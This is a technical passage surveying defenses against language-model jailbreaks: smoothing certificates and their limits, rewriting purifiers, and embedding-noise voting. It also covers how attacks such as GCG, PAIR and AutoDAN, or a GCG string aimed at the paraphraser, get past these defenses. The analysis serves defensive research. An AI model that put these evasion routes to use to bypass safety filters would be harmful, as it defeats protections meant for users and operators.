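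Trying every erasure soon becomes impossible. Running the detector on randomly altered copies of the prompt and averaging the results takes less computation. In *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) derive the strongest guarantee available for such a system and present a new attack on defenses that use no randomness.

Let x be a harmful prompt, and let p(z|x) be the probability that the randomization turns it into the copy z. The detector gives each copy a score f(z) from 0 (safe) to 1 (harmful). The average over all copies is

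$$g(x) = \sum_z f(z)\,p(z|x)$$

and the system refuses the prompt if g is at least some threshold τ (tau). Write p_A for the value of g on the untampered prompt. The attacker changes up to d tokens to push g as low as possible:

$$p_{adv} = \min_{x_{adv}} g(x_{adv}) \quad \text{where } x_{adv} \text{ differs from } x \text{ in at most } d \text{ tokens}$$

If p_adv is still at least τ, no attack within the budget can get through. Nobody can compute this minimum directly, because there are far too many possible attacks and the detector is a large neural network. The solution is to ignore everything about the detector except its average p_A, and to ask how badly any detector with that average could do:

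$$\min_{f'} \sum_z f'(z)\,p(z|x_{adv}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_z f'(z)\,p(z|x) = p_A, \quad 0 \leq f'(z) \leq 1$$

This is a version of the fractional knapsack problem, which involves filling a bag with items that can be split. Each copy z is an item. Its weight is p(z|x), the chance that the clean prompt produces it, and its value is p(z|x_adv), the chance that the attacked prompt does. The bag must hold a weight of exactly p_A at the lowest possible total value. The best method is to take items in increasing order of value per unit of weight.

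The worst detector flags the copies that the attacked prompt rarely or never produces. Its flags give a good average on the clean prompt but almost no protection against the attack. A real detector probably does not behave this badly, but the average on the clean prompt alone cannot rule it out. The bound is therefore the best possible without more information about the detector.

### How much text must be hidden

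The calculation is easy for masking, which hides each token independently with probability β (beta), so β is roughly the share of tokens hidden. If the attacker has changed d tokens, a masked copy of the clean prompt hides all d of those positions with probability β^d, and the attacked prompt produces each of these copies equally often. Any other copy shows at least one original token that the attacker has replaced, so the attacked prompt never produces it.

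Copies of the second sort have a total probability of 1 − β^d. The worst detector places as much of its score there as will fit, which leaves

$$p_{adv} \geq p_A - (1 - \beta^d)$$

If a detector flags every masked copy of a harmful prompt (p_A = 1) and the threshold is 0.5, as in a majority vote, the certificate requires β^d ≥ 0.5. The system must then hide 50% of the text to cover one changed token, 87% to cover five, and 97% to cover twenty. The average AdvBench request has about 16 tokens, so at 87% about two would remain visible.

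No detector could be perfect on so little text. Chen and colleagues quantify this limit using K, the smallest number of tokens whose removal would leave a request harmless. If a harmful request needs both an action and a target, K might be 2. The mask hides all K tokens with probability β^K, and an accurate detector then has nothing to flag, so p_A is at most 1 − β^K.

Substituting this into the masking bound gives a bleak result. At a threshold of 0.5, certifying a single changed token requires

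$$\beta - \beta^{K} \geq 0.5$$

For any β, the left-hand side is at most 0.38 when K = 3 and 0.47 when K = 4, so only requests with five or more critical tokens can qualify. Chen and colleagues estimated K by hand for 50 AdvBench requests and found an average of about 3.1. A majority vote therefore cannot certify a typical request against even one changed token, however much of it is masked.

### Thresholds close to zero

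Chen and colleagues nonetheless certify more than one token. The average certified radius on AdvBench is 2.02 tokens with GPT-4o as the detector and a random 10% of tokens replaced. It is 6.41 tokens with Llama 3 (8 billion parameters), 25% of tokens replaced, and attacks limited to the later part of the prompt. These results come from random replacement instead of masking, but the two methods give almost the same certificate for the same p_A when the vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens. In both cases, another model first tries to repair the damaged text, and the detector then runs on the repaired version.

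The radii are possible because the threshold is 0.000046. The system refuses a prompt if about one copy in 22,000 looks harmful, which is close to erase-and-check's rule that a single flag is enough. Recalculating the averages for higher thresholds, over three detectors at a 10% noise rate, Chen and colleagues found:

| Threshold τ | Average radius, masking | Average radius, random replacement |
|---|---|---|
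| 0.000046 | 1.64 | 1.63 |
| 0.001 | 1.15 | 1.11 |
| 0.01 | 0.89 | 0.79 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

Enforcing the low threshold takes a lot of computation. An attack that brings the score down exactly to the threshold leaves one copy in 22,000 looking harmful. The system would need to check about 65,000 copies to have a 95% chance of finding one that looks harmful. If it checked 100, it would detect the attack about once in 200 tries. Chen and colleagues used a million copies per prompt, and their full set of certificates, with 50 prompts in each configuration, took about two weeks on eight data-center GPUs. A chatbot operator could not do this for every message, and a version with ten or a hundred copies would not have the guarantee.

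To limit false refusals, the detector may wrongly flag no more than one in 22,000 noisy copies of a harmless prompt. To choose the threshold, Chen and colleagues made 100,000 noisy copies of each prompt in MTBench, a set of general chat questions. If a detector flags none of a prompt's 100,000 copies, its true false-alarm rate on that prompt is below 0.000046 with 99% confidence. Chen and colleagues point out that they chose the threshold on these same prompts, so the result does not independently estimate how often honest users would be refused. A fairer test would use harmless questions on sensitive topics, such as the harmless half of JailbreakBench.

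Such questions will probably cause trouble, because a certified radius of one token means that the detector flags every prompt that differs from the harmful one in a single token. If "Write a tutorial on how to make a bomb" had a radius of one, the system would have to refuse "Write a tutorial on how to make a cake". This could easily happen in practice, since some copies would hide the word "cake" and a repair model might occasionally fill the gap with "bomb". At this threshold, a few such copies are enough for a refusal.

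If the radius is K or more, the system must refuse some harmless prompts. The largest radius that avoids this averages 2.12 tokens by hand estimates, so the GPT-4o detector's 2.02 is near the limit. With Llama 3 as the detector, the average radius for masking rose from 1.82 to 2.76 when GPT-4o did the repairs. Chen and colleagues explain that GPT-4o can rebuild a harmful-looking request from its context after the critical words are removed. The larger radius counts as a stronger defense by the usual measure, but it leaves honest users worse off.

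The 6.41-token radius calls for similar caution, because the first ten tokens of the prompt in that experiment are exempt from both the noise and the attack. The system adds padding at the end and applies the noise to everything after the tenth token. Since an average request has only 16 tokens, the detector always receives most of it intact. Raising the noise rate from 25% to 50% increases the radius from 6.41 to 11.47, and at 100% the radius is infinite. At that rate the detector uses only the first ten tokens, so nothing that an attacker or an honest user writes after them can affect the result.

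Even 6.41 tokens is well short of a 20-token GCG suffix. The certificates also measure an attack only by how many tokens it replaces, so inserting one word at the start of a prompt can use up the whole budget by shifting every later token. Chen and colleagues say that their method does not cover insertions, deletions or long jailbreaks like those from PAIR.

The same calculation works for characters. With random character swaps in front of a detector, the average radius ranges from 2.25 characters for Vicuna to 3.84 for GPT-4o. Unlike the k-unstable certificate, this guarantee requires no assumption about attacks, but it covers less than one average word.

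### Why the guarantee is about a verdict

Both methods certify that a detector will go on calling a harmful prompt harmful. Neither certifies anything about the chatbot's answer. Chen and colleagues show how the mathematics could apply to answers: let f(z) be 1 if the answer to copy z is safe and 0 if it isn't, so that g(x) is the chance of a safe answer. The difficulty is the size of the numbers. With 25% of tokens masked and two changed, the bound guarantees at most

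$$\beta^d = 0.25^2 \approx 6\%$$

even if every answer to the clean prompt was safe. A proof that 6% of copies will set off an alarm can be useful, because the operator can decide to refuse whenever 1% do. A proof that at least 6% of answers will be safe is worthless.

Another option is to certify that the model will not begin its answer with "Sure", the opening that GCG targets, but an attacker could target a different opening.

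Certifying a detector has an advantage for honest users, because the chatbot can answer the prompt exactly as they typed it, as in SmoothLLM's vote-only variant. The only losses are false refusals, delay and extra computation.

The guarantee covers only harmful prompts. A small change cannot make a certified harmful prompt pass, but a typo might still get a harmless prompt refused. Kumar and colleagues leave this case out because, they argue, users have no reason to make their own harmless prompts look harmful. That is reasonable for a private chat, but less so when the chatbot also reads documents or web pages, where someone else could plant a few words to trigger a refusal.

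### The error in Certified Semantic Smoothing

The certified radii reported for Certified Semantic Smoothing do not follow from its proof. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (Cheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports an average certified radius of 14.6 tokens for the method, with only 30% of the text hidden and almost no loss of usefulness. If the radii were valid, the method would seem to escape these limits.

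The method doesn't change the operator's instructions or the chat formatting. In each copy of the prompt, it keeps a random k of the user's N tokens and stops the model from attending to the others. The model, a version of Llama 3 that Cheng and colleagues trained on prompts with gaps, labels each copy safe or harmful, and the method uses the majority label. Let p_A be the share of copies with the winning label and p_B the share with the other.

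Now suppose the attacker changes r tokens. The chance that a copy keeps none of them is

$$\rho = \binom{N-r}{k} \Big/ \binom{N}{k}$$

and such a copy is the same as it would have been without the attack. In the worst case, every other copy switches to the wrong label. The winner then loses up to 1 − ρ, and the loser gains as much. The verdict is safe only if the original lead was larger than both shifts together:

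$$p_A - p_B > 2(1 - \rho)$$

The proof ends with this line, but the theorem it is meant to establish and the algorithm that calculates the radii both have 1 − 2ρ on the right-hand side, which is smaller by 1. A lead can never exceed 1, so the error is as large as the whole range of possible leads.

A simple example shows that the printed theorem is false. Suppose a detector labels every copy of a harmful prompt as harmful, except copies containing a certain trigger word, which it labels "safe". The lead on the clean prompt is 1. With 70% of tokens kept, ρ for one changed token is 0.3, so the printed condition requires a lead of only 0.4 and certifies the prompt. But if an attacker changes one token to the trigger word, the word will appear in 70% of the copies and the vote will come out "safe". Cheng and colleagues describe almost the same detector to argue that nobody could improve on their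 bound.

With the correct condition, a certificate needs ρ to be above one half. Keeping 50% of the tokens or more therefore certifies nothing, not even one changed token. The largest possible radii at lower rates follow from the fact that ρ is at most (1 − k/N)^r. At 30%, one changed token gives ρ = 0.7, but two give at most 0.49. At 10%, six tokens give at most 0.53 and seven at most 0.48. The table sets these limits beside the reported radii and the scores on the MMLU exam, on which blind guessing earns 25%:

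| Tokens kept | Reported median radius | Largest radius the proof allows | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28 | 6 | 34.2% |
| 20% | 24 | 3 | 48.6% |
| 30% | 21 | 1 | 56.1% |
| 40% | 18 | 1 | 62.4% |
| 50% | 15 | 0 | 65.8% |
| 70% | 8 | 0 | 67.9% |
| 90% | 1 | 0 | 68.3% |

Certifying even one token requires keeping less than half of the text, so the guarantee does not cover even one token at the 70% setting that Cheng and colleagues recommend. They call 70% the "sweet spot" because the MMLU score is almost as high there as at 90%. At 40%, the score is about six points lower than at 90%. Certifying six tokens would require a model that does little better than guessing.

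The wrong formula doesn't fully explain the reported radii either. At 70% retention, ρ is at most 0.3^r, and with the paper's 100,000 samples and 99.9% confidence, even the printed condition fails for radii above seven tokens. Neither formula allows an average radius of 14.6 or a median of 8.

The usefulness figures also conflict. Cheng and colleagues define benign accuracy as accuracy on MMLU, but they report 94.1% at the 70% setting in their main comparison and 67.9% in the table of retention rates. Using the masked copies only for the verdict would avoid the MMLU loss, but the paper has no separate figure for false refusals.

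The results against actual attacks don't depend on the proof. At 70% retention, GCG's success rate was 1.2%, compared with 84.2% against the original model, and two other automatic attacks had similarly low success rates. These results cover only the attacks that Cheng and colleagues tried and offer no guarantee for any others, though the numbers may well be right and the special training may be a good idea.

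### Certificates for synonyms

The correct condition appears in another paper from the same year. Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *CluCERT*, certify the label that a language model gives a text, such as "positive" for a review, when an attacker replaces some of the words. Their system makes many copies, keeps s of the n words in each and swaps the others for synonyms, then takes a majority vote. Their condition for d changed words is

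$$p_c - p_j > 2\gamma\left(1 - \binom{n-d}{s} \Big/ \binom{n}{s}\right)$$

where p_c is the share of the winning label and p_j that of any other. With γ (gamma) equal to 1, this is the line that ends the proof of Certified Semantic Smoothing.

The factor γ, which lies between 0 and 1, represents how stable the label is under the synonym swaps. A smaller γ gives a larger radius. If the system keeps 70% of the words, certifying one changed word requires γ to be below about 0.71. The guarantee therefore depends on evidence that γ stays that low for every attack in the budget, including attacks that choose words to make the label unstable.

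Two further steps make the radius harder to interpret. A language model first shortens the text to its most important words, and the certificate counts changes to the shortened version. Changing one word in the original might alter which words are kept, and so use up several words of the budget. The system also groups the copies by meaning and counts votes only in the largest group, but the theorem limits how far an attacker can shift the vote over all copies. A complete guarantee would also have to limit the attacker's influence on which group is largest.

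## Rewriting the prompt before the model reads it

A certificate that covers two changed tokens gives little protection against an attacker who can write a whole new prompt. Text purification instead rewrites the prompt, usually by having a language model restate the request in other words. This changes most of the tokens at once, which is usually enough to break a GCG suffix, and the protected model receives fluent text instead of typos. Both safety and usefulness then depend on how well the rewriter interprets the request.

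### Paraphrasing and retokenization

The first tests appeared in September 2023, in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*. Jain and colleagues had ChatGPT paraphrase each prompt in at most 100 tokens, then gave the result to one of three small open models. The table shows how often the models complied, in percent:

| Model | GCG attack | GCG attack, paraphrased | Same requests, no attack |
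|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 79 | 5 | 5 |
| Guanaco | 96 | 33 | 31 |
| Alpaca | 96 | 88 | 95 |

Paraphrasing removed the attack but left the harmful request, so each model responded roughly as it usually would. Vicuna became safe again because it refuses most plain harmful requests. Alpaca refuses almost none, and it improved slightly because ChatGPT, which did the paraphrasing, sometimes declined to rewrite a harmful prompt.

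Paraphrasing lowered answer quality by about 10% for Vicuna and Alpaca and 15% for Guanaco on AlpacaEval, a test in which a language model compares answers with those of a reference model. Quality fell partly because ChatGPT occasionally answered a question instead of rewording it. Vicuna then received the answer as its prompt and thanked the user for the information. Jain and colleagues suggest paraphrasing only the prompts that a detector has flagged. A false alarm would then give an honest user a somewhat worse answer instead of a refusal.

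They also tried a milder method, retokenization, which keeps the text but changes how it is split into tokens. A tokenizer builds tokens by merging shorter pieces, so if it randomly skips some merges, "studying" may reach the model as "study" and "ing". With 40% of merges skipped, GCG's success rate fell from 79% to 52% on Vicuna and from 95% to 52% on Guanaco, but rose from 70% to 78% on Falcon. Vicuna's AlpacaEval score fell from 54.4% to 47.6%, so retokenization lowered its output quality about as much as paraphrasing did, while stopping far fewer attacks.

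Vicuna also complied with 11% of plain harmful requests after retokenization, up from 6%. Jain and colleagues suspect that safety training teaches models to refuse harmful requests only when they are split into the usual tokens. Pratap and colleagues later offered a similar explanation for jailbreaks that worked better with typos.

### SemanticSmooth

Ji, Hou and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing*, combined rewriting with SmoothLLM's majority vote. Their system, SemanticSmooth, handles a prompt in four steps:

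1. A small neural network, the policy, reads the prompt and gives a probability to each of seven operations: correct the spelling, put the verbs in the past tense, substitute synonyms, translate into French, summarize, paraphrase, or reformat as a structured document.
2. For each of ten copies, the system draws one operation and has the protected model carry it out.
3. The model answers all ten rewritten prompts, and GPT-3.5 judges whether each answer is a refusal.
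4. The system returns a random answer from the majority side.

Ji and colleagues trained the policy to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{attacks}}[-\text{JUDGE}(F(T(x')))] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{harmless}}[\text{CORRECT}(F(T(x)))]$$

where T is the operation drawn and F is the model's answer. JUDGE is 1 if the model complies and −1 if it refuses, and CORRECT is 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. The policy therefore earns points for refused attacks and for correct answers to harmless prompts.

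The results below are for Vicuna, in percent. The attacks are replays of 50 jailbreaks found on the undefended model. In the single-operation rows, all ten copies undergo the same operation:

| Operation | GCG success | PAIR success | InstructionFollowing | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 100 | 100 | 46.8 | 86.9 |
| Correct spelling | 14 | 52 | 42.9 | 81.9 |
| Past tense | 22 | 50 | 42.0 | 79.9 |
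| Synonyms | 10 | 48 | 37.8 | 74.5 |
| Translate | 8 | 46 | 30.1 | 65.7 |
| Reformat | 6 | 34 | 35.8 | 60.1 |
| Paraphrase | 12 | 40 | 40.7 | 76.0 |
| Summarize | 4 | 28 | 29.1 | 63.1 |
| Random choice | 8 | 44 | 30.7 | 68.2 |
| Learned policy | 2 | 20 | 44.2 | 84.4 |

Correcting the spelling halves PAIR's success rate, even though PAIR prompts contain almost no spelling errors and come through nearly unchanged. This is probably because PAIR stops as soon as one answer passes its judge, so its successes include prompts that work only occasionally. Such a prompt will usually lose a vote over ten answers, even if nobody rewrites it. About half of the protection against PAIR in this table may therefore come from the vote rather than the rewriting. A control with ten unaltered copies would settle this, but Ji and colleagues don't report one.

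Among the single operations, those that stop the most PAIR attacks also lower AlpacaEval scores the most. The policy avoids this tradeoff by mostly summarizing or reformatting attacks and mostly correcting the spelling or changing the tense of harmless prompts. In effect, it detects attacks and edits them more heavily. If it misclassifies an attack as harmless, it will probably make only a light edit, and light edits leave about half of the PAIR prompts working.

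The policy was trained on 50 GCG prompts, 50 PAIR prompts and 50 prompts from InstructionFollowing, so three of the four columns show its results on the kinds of prompt it learned from. The fairer tests are AlpacaEval and AutoDAN, an attack that refines handwritten jailbreaks by a process modeled on evolution. The policy did well on both. AutoDAN's success rate on Vicuna fell from 100% to 26%, and the 2.5-point loss on AlpacaEval could be due to chance, since only 200 prompts were used.

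Results for the other two models show that the loss of usefulness depends heavily on which model does the rewriting. GPT-3.5's AlpacaEval score fell only from 92.7% to 90.3%, while PAIR's success rate against it fell from 92% to 28%. Llama 2's AlpacaEval score fell by 8.5 points, and its InstructionFollowing score fell from 44.7% to 31.1%. In the version of the paper published in December 2025, Ji, Hou and colleagues (2025) attribute Llama 2's losses to its weaker ability to follow the rewriting instructions.

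The published version adds the 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, with similar results, but not their harmless counterparts, which would have been a useful test of the policy. If the policy misclassifies a question about medication doses as an attack, it may summarize the question and leave out the patient's weight.

In the published version's timing tests, SemanticSmooth took 51.4 seconds per attack prompt on a single graphics processor, compared with 7.8 for SmoothLLM and 0.7 without a defense. With four processors, SemanticSmooth took 3.4 seconds. Four processors alone could not make it 15 times faster, so the parallel runs presumably also handled several copies at once on each processor. Each request still needs ten rewrites, ten answers and ten judgments.

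### Damage first, then repair

Another approach is to damage the prompt at random and then repair it. *Advancing the Robustness of Large Language Models through Self-Denoised Smoothing* (Ji, Hou and colleagues, 2024) describes SelfDenoise, an early version built by much of the same team. SelfDenoise masks random words in several copies of the prompt, has the model fill the gaps, and takes a vote on the answers. Above a masking rate of 60%, it deletes the masked words instead, because the model's guesses would stray too far from the original.

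With 30% of the words masked and the prompt then repaired, Vicuna refused all of the replayed GCG attacks and 86% of the replayed PAIR attacks. Without the repair step, it refused 86% of the GCG attacks and 78% of the PAIR attacks. Repaired prompts draw fewer confused replies, and the scoring, like phrase matching, counted such replies against the defense, so this may account for part of the improvement.

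Ji and colleagues tested SelfDenoise on harmless inputs only in two classification tasks, using another model. With SelfDenoise, that model labeled 90% of film reviews correctly, compared with 89% without a defense. A few wrong guesses about missing words usually don't obscure a reviewer's opinion, but a wrong guess about the departure time changes a question about trains.

*Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) surveys related purifiers, including MaskPure, which masks and refills words, and DiffuseDef, which removes noise from a classifier's internal representation of a text. Developers tested these purifiers on text classifiers, so the results provide little evidence of how well they would defend against jailbreaks.

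*Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (Lin, Niu and colleagues, May 2026) combines SmoothLLM's random edits with SemanticSmooth's repairs. The system makes ten copies of the prompt and randomly inserts, replaces or deletes characters or words in each. It then repairs each copy with one of SemanticSmooth's seven operations, chosen at random or by a learned policy, and has the model answer it. If more than half of the answers comply, the system answers the original prompt. Otherwise it returns one of the refusals.

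To measure what the repair adds, Lin and colleagues left it out. GCG's success rates, in percent, were:

| Model | No defense | Damage only | Damage and repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 95.2 | 7.2 | 0 |
| Llama 2 | 49.4 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5 | 19.4 | 10.3 | 1.0 |

The last column matches the results for the learned policy. With randomly chosen repairs, 3.4% of attacks succeeded on Vicuna and 3.1% on Qwen2.5, so some of the improvement comes from the policy. The ablation omits repair without damage, which is SemanticSmooth. In Lin and colleagues' own tests, 2.2%, 0% and 2.4% of attacks succeeded on the three models when SemanticSmooth used a learned policy. Adding damage therefore lowered GCG's success rate by at most about two percentage points.

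The ablation does not measure answer quality, although restoring it is a main purpose of the repair. The only evidence is one example, a request for a letter "in all lowercase letters" urging a friend to vote. When three of the prompt's 16 words were damaged, Vicuna's letter began with a capital. The repaired prompt called for a message "using only lowercase letters", and Vicuna wrote one.

The repair worked because the word "lowercase" was undamaged. Damaging three of the 16 words at random would affect "lowercase" in about 19% of copies. Given only "in all" and "letters", a repair model might be just as likely to fill in "capital".

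The example also doesn't match the algorithm. If the system answers the original prompt after a favorable vote, as in SmoothLLM's vote-only variant, rewriting can hurt an honest user's results only by causing false refusals. But with randomly chosen rewrites, Vicuna's InstructionFollowing score fell from 38.1% to 30.5%. Either the system refused about a fifth of the harmless tasks that Vicuna would have done correctly, or the tests scored answers to rewritten prompts.

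### The guarantee for Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing

The "guaranteed" in the paper's title refers to a theorem about the vote. Let α be the chance that the model refuses one damaged and repaired copy of a jailbreak. With N copies, the system refuses the jailbreak with probability at least 1 − ε if

$$\alpha \geq \frac{1}{2} + \sqrt{\frac{1}{2N}\ln\frac{1}{\epsilon}}$$

This is Hoeffding's inequality, a general result from 1963 about how far the average of independent trials is likely to stray from its expected value. To use it, an operator must already know that the model refuses a single altered copy more than half the time, which nobody knows for a new jailbreak.

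The Hoeffding bound, which Lin and colleagues call tight, is considerably looser than the exact binomial formula from the SmoothLLM proof. For a 95% guarantee with ten copies, Hoeffding's inequality requires α to be at least 0.887, while the exact formula requires only 0.70. With two copies, the inequality guarantees at most 63%, even if the model refuses every copy and so the vote never fails. Lin and colleagues recommend two copies as a setting that takes less compute and report GCG success rates of 1% or less for it on Llama 2, a good result that doesn't follow from the theorem.

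They then try to show that enough damage will make α large. Writing α(q) for the refusal rate when the system damages a share q of the prompt, they assume

$$\alpha(q) \geq \alpha(0) + Lq$$

and call L the Lipschitz constant of α. A Lipschitz constant limits how fast a function can change:

$$|\alpha(q) - \alpha(q')| \leq L\,|q - q'|$$

A Lipschitz constant L sets a maximum rate of change, but the argument needs a minimum rate of improvement. If a role-play jailbreak survives every level of damage, α is always zero. This satisfies the Lipschitz condition for any L but violates the assumption whenever L and q are above zero. The assumption therefore amounts to saying that damaging the prompt works against the jailbreak, and the paper gives no measured value of L for any attack.

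Lin and colleagues also argue that repair raises L because it changes more of the original text than damage alone does. They treat every change as harmful to the attack, but a paraphrase can replace every word of a pretext and still keep the pretext. In their own plot of a few prompts in embedding space, the failed defenses moved the prompt farther than the successful ones did.

### Learning which tokens to keep

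Instead of rewriting, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Protecting Your LLMs with Information Bottleneck*, trained a small model to pick out the important tokens in a prompt and replace the rest with periods. Their system, IBProtector, needs only one altered copy and one answer. In principle, the small model looks for the shortened prompt X_sub that minimizes

$$\alpha\, I(X; X_{\text{sub}}) - I(Y; X_{\text{sub}})$$

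where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one text reveals about another, and α sets the balance between the two terms. The first term penalizes keeping too much of the prompt X. The second rewards keeping whatever helps to predict the right response Y, which is a refusal for an attack and an ordinary answer for a harmless question. In practice, the small model gives each token a probability of being kept, and the training pulls these probabilities toward one half.

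IBProtector cut PAIR's success rate on Vicuna from 87.5% to 19.2% and GCG's from 82.5% to 1.7%, about the same as SemanticSmooth in the same tests. Three attacks absent from IBProtector's training data, including AutoDAN, together succeeded 18.9% of the time on Vicuna with IBProtector and 49.2% with SemanticSmooth. But PAIR succeeded 52% of the time when Liu and colleagues ran it directly against Vicuna defended by IBProtector.

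Vicuna answered 96.5% of 230 trivia questions with IBProtector and 97.8% without it, a small drop for honest users. However, this rate measures only whether the model answers, not whether the answer is right. The model may still reply confidently to a trivia question that has lost a name or a date.

### How rewriters fail

A rewriter may keep the attack and make it clearer. Ji and colleagues had Vicuna paraphrase 100 GCG jailbreaks. It dropped the suffix in only 17 and turned the gibberish in the other 83 into a readable instruction, such as a request for a cheerful tone, a role-play or an answer in code. One garbled suffix on a request about identity theft became "using mathematical concepts as a humorous approach", and Vicuna's answer to the original jailbreak had also offered mathematical equations and humor.

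Most of these attacks still failed after paraphrasing, probably because a fluent harmful request is easier to recognize as harmful. A rewriter's misunderstandings also help or hurt fluent attacks less. In one PAIR prompt, the model plays a character in a world where mail fraud is legal. A summary of the prompt was shorter but kept the character and the demand to begin with "Sure, here is an explanation". A faithful summary has to keep both because they are part of what the user asked for.

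Honest users often need the details that rewriting changes or removes. The past-tense operation turned a request to write a film review into "Wrote a detailed review", which is no longer a request. If a user asks the model to find the spelling mistakes in a paragraph, it may find none because the purifier has already corrected them. Summarizing is risky for long prompts with many conditions. Jain and colleagues suspect that paraphrasing does more damage to prompts that include worked examples for the model to imitate.

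The rewriter is also a language model, so the untrusted text it reads can override its instruction to rewrite. This can happen unintentionally, as when ChatGPT answered questions it should have paraphrased. Jain and colleagues exploited this weakness by using GCG to find a string that made Llama 2, acting as the paraphraser, output a chosen ten-token attack word for word, which could then be passed to the protected model. They needed the paraphraser's weights, which an operator can keep secret. In SemanticSmooth, the protected model does its own rewriting, so an attacker who has its weights can target the rewriting step too, although the attack would still have to survive several random operations and win the vote.

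## Noise in the embeddings and noise as a test for jailbreaks

A typo or a careless paraphrase can change a question before the model reads it. Noise in the embeddings does less damage, because a small change to a token's embedding doesn't necessarily turn the token into a different one. Alternatively, an operator can use noisy copies of a prompt only to test for jailbreaks. If the noise makes the model start refusing, the prompt was probably a jailbreak. Otherwise, the model answers the original prompt.

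### RESTA

Hase, Rashid and colleagues (2025), in *Smoothed Embeddings for Robust Language Models*, built a defense called RESTA (Randomized Embedding Smoothing and Token Aggregation), which votes on the answer one token at a time:

1. The system converts the prompt to embeddings and makes k copies. In each copy it adds fresh random noise to every token the user wrote, but not to the operator's instructions or the chat formatting.
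2. The model picks the most likely next token for each copy.
3. The most common pick becomes the next token of the answer, and the system appends it, without noise, to all k copies.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until the answer has l tokens.
5. The model writes the rest in the ordinary way, from the clean prompt and the l tokens chosen so far.

Hase and colleagues used ten copies and voted on the first 20 tokens. RESTA, like GCG, relies on the theory that the opening of an answer usually determines the rest. It needs no judge or second model. For a 300-token answer, the model makes 480 token predictions, compared with 3,000 for SmoothLLM with ten copies, but it must still process the prompt eleven times.

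The vote can start a compliant answer even when most copies would refuse, because refusals can open in several ways and the winning token needs only to be the most common. If four copies pick "Sure" and the six that would refuse split evenly between "I" and "As", the answer starts with "Sure". All ten copies then continue from "Sure", so the later votes will probably continue the compliant answer.

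From token 21 on, the model also reads the jailbreak intact, so an answer with a noncommittal opening could still turn harmful. Hase and colleagues cut off the answers to attacks at 150 tokens, so they would have missed any that turned harmful after that point.

The same switch also helps honest users, because most of a long answer comes from the prompt as they typed it. But a short reply such as "It is due at 10:55" ends before token 20, so it depends entirely on the noisy copies.

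### Noise along the embedding's own direction

The obvious way to add noise is to change every number in an embedding e independently. This is isotropic noise, which has no preferred direction:

$$e' = e + z, \quad z \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

Here z is a list of random numbers as long as the embedding, and σ (sigma) is the typical size of each. Hase and colleagues compared this with noise along the embedding's own direction, which needs only one random number per token:

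$$e' = e + z\,\frac{e}{\|e\|}, \quad z \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

Directional noise changes the vector's length but not its direction, unless z is negative enough to reverse it. Hase and colleagues tried it because the direction may carry the token's meaning. The design of the two models they tested, Vicuna and Llama 2, supports this. In both models, the first layer rescales each vector to a standard size before using it, so it treats a longer or shorter vector as the same token. The length affects only how much the token's own embedding counts relative to what the layers add to it.

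On Vicuna, raising the σ of isotropic noise from 0.01 to 0.04 cut GCG's success rate from close to its undefended 94% to zero. Directional noise needed a σ between 0.2 and 1.2 for a similar effect. Isotropic noise changes all 5,120 numbers in a Vicuna embedding at once, so its typical total length is σ√5120, or 0.7 to 2.9 over the isotropic range. Directional noise therefore stops GCG while moving each embedding less than half as far, despite its larger σ.

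These are the results for directional noise on Vicuna, in percent:

| Defense | GCG success | PAIR success | AlpacaEval | InstructionFollowing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94 | 84.1 | 61.5 | 47.0 |
| SmoothLLM (10% swaps) | 7 | 65.8 | 27.8 | 24.0 |
| RESTA, σ = 0.4 | not given | 50 | 60.5 | 44.4 |
| RESTA, σ = 0.8 | 9 | not given | 57.7 | 31.4 |
| RESTA, σ = 1.0 | 2 | 30.4 | 50.3 | 27.5 |

RESTA beats SmoothLLM on every measure at σ = 1.0. At σ = 0.4, the milder noise stopped about two fifths of the working PAIR attacks and barely reduced the model's usefulness to honest users. Voting cannot explain this result, as it might for SemanticSmooth, because the model always picks its most likely token, so all ten copies would give the same answer without noise. Some fluent jailbreaks therefore seem to be fragile, at least to this kind of change.

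Stronger protection reduces usefulness much more. At σ = 1.0, Vicuna completes about two fifths fewer InstructionFollowing tasks. AlpacaEval scores fall by less, perhaps because its judge does not penalize small lapses. A program that checks for "all lowercase letters" fails an answer for a single capital, even in the opening words, which RESTA chooses from noisy copies of the prompt.

Hase and colleagues also chose the noise to suit each attack. They used a third kind, which changes each number in the embedding in proportion to its size, against RandomSearch on Vicuna, and the attack's success rate fell from 96% to 44%. They used a fourth kind, which leaves out the component along the embedding, against the same attack on Llama 2, and the success rate fell from 69% to zero. An operator, however, has to choose one setting before seeing any attack. Of the settings in the table, only σ = 1.0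 has results for both GCG and PAIR.

An ablation of RESTA kept the voting but replaced the embedding noise with character edits, to separate the effect of the noise from that of the voting. With character edits, GCG still succeeded 44% of the time and the AlpacaEval score was 47.5%. Embedding noise gave both a lower attack success rate and a higher AlpacaEval score.

The method also works on models that accept images. In *Directional Embedding Smoothing for Robust Vision Language Models*, a workshop poster from April 2026, Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino added noise to the combined sequence of image and text embeddings. Adding noise to the pixels sometimes helps the attacker. With directional noise, attack success on a large set of image-and-text jailbreaks fell from 50.1% to 25.9% for LLaVA-1.5 and from 56.3% to 28.5% for Gemma 3. Accuracy on ScienceQA, a set of science questions, fell from 64.1%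 to 61.4% for LLaVA-1.5 and from 71.4% to 69.3% for Gemma 3.

That is a good tradeoff, though about a quarter of the attacks still worked and none of them were designed to get around the defense. The best σ was 0.005 for one model and 0.425 for the other, so an operator would have to tune it for each model. The version on the poster also votes on every token of the answer, which loses RESTA's savings in computation.

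### When noise loosens a refusal

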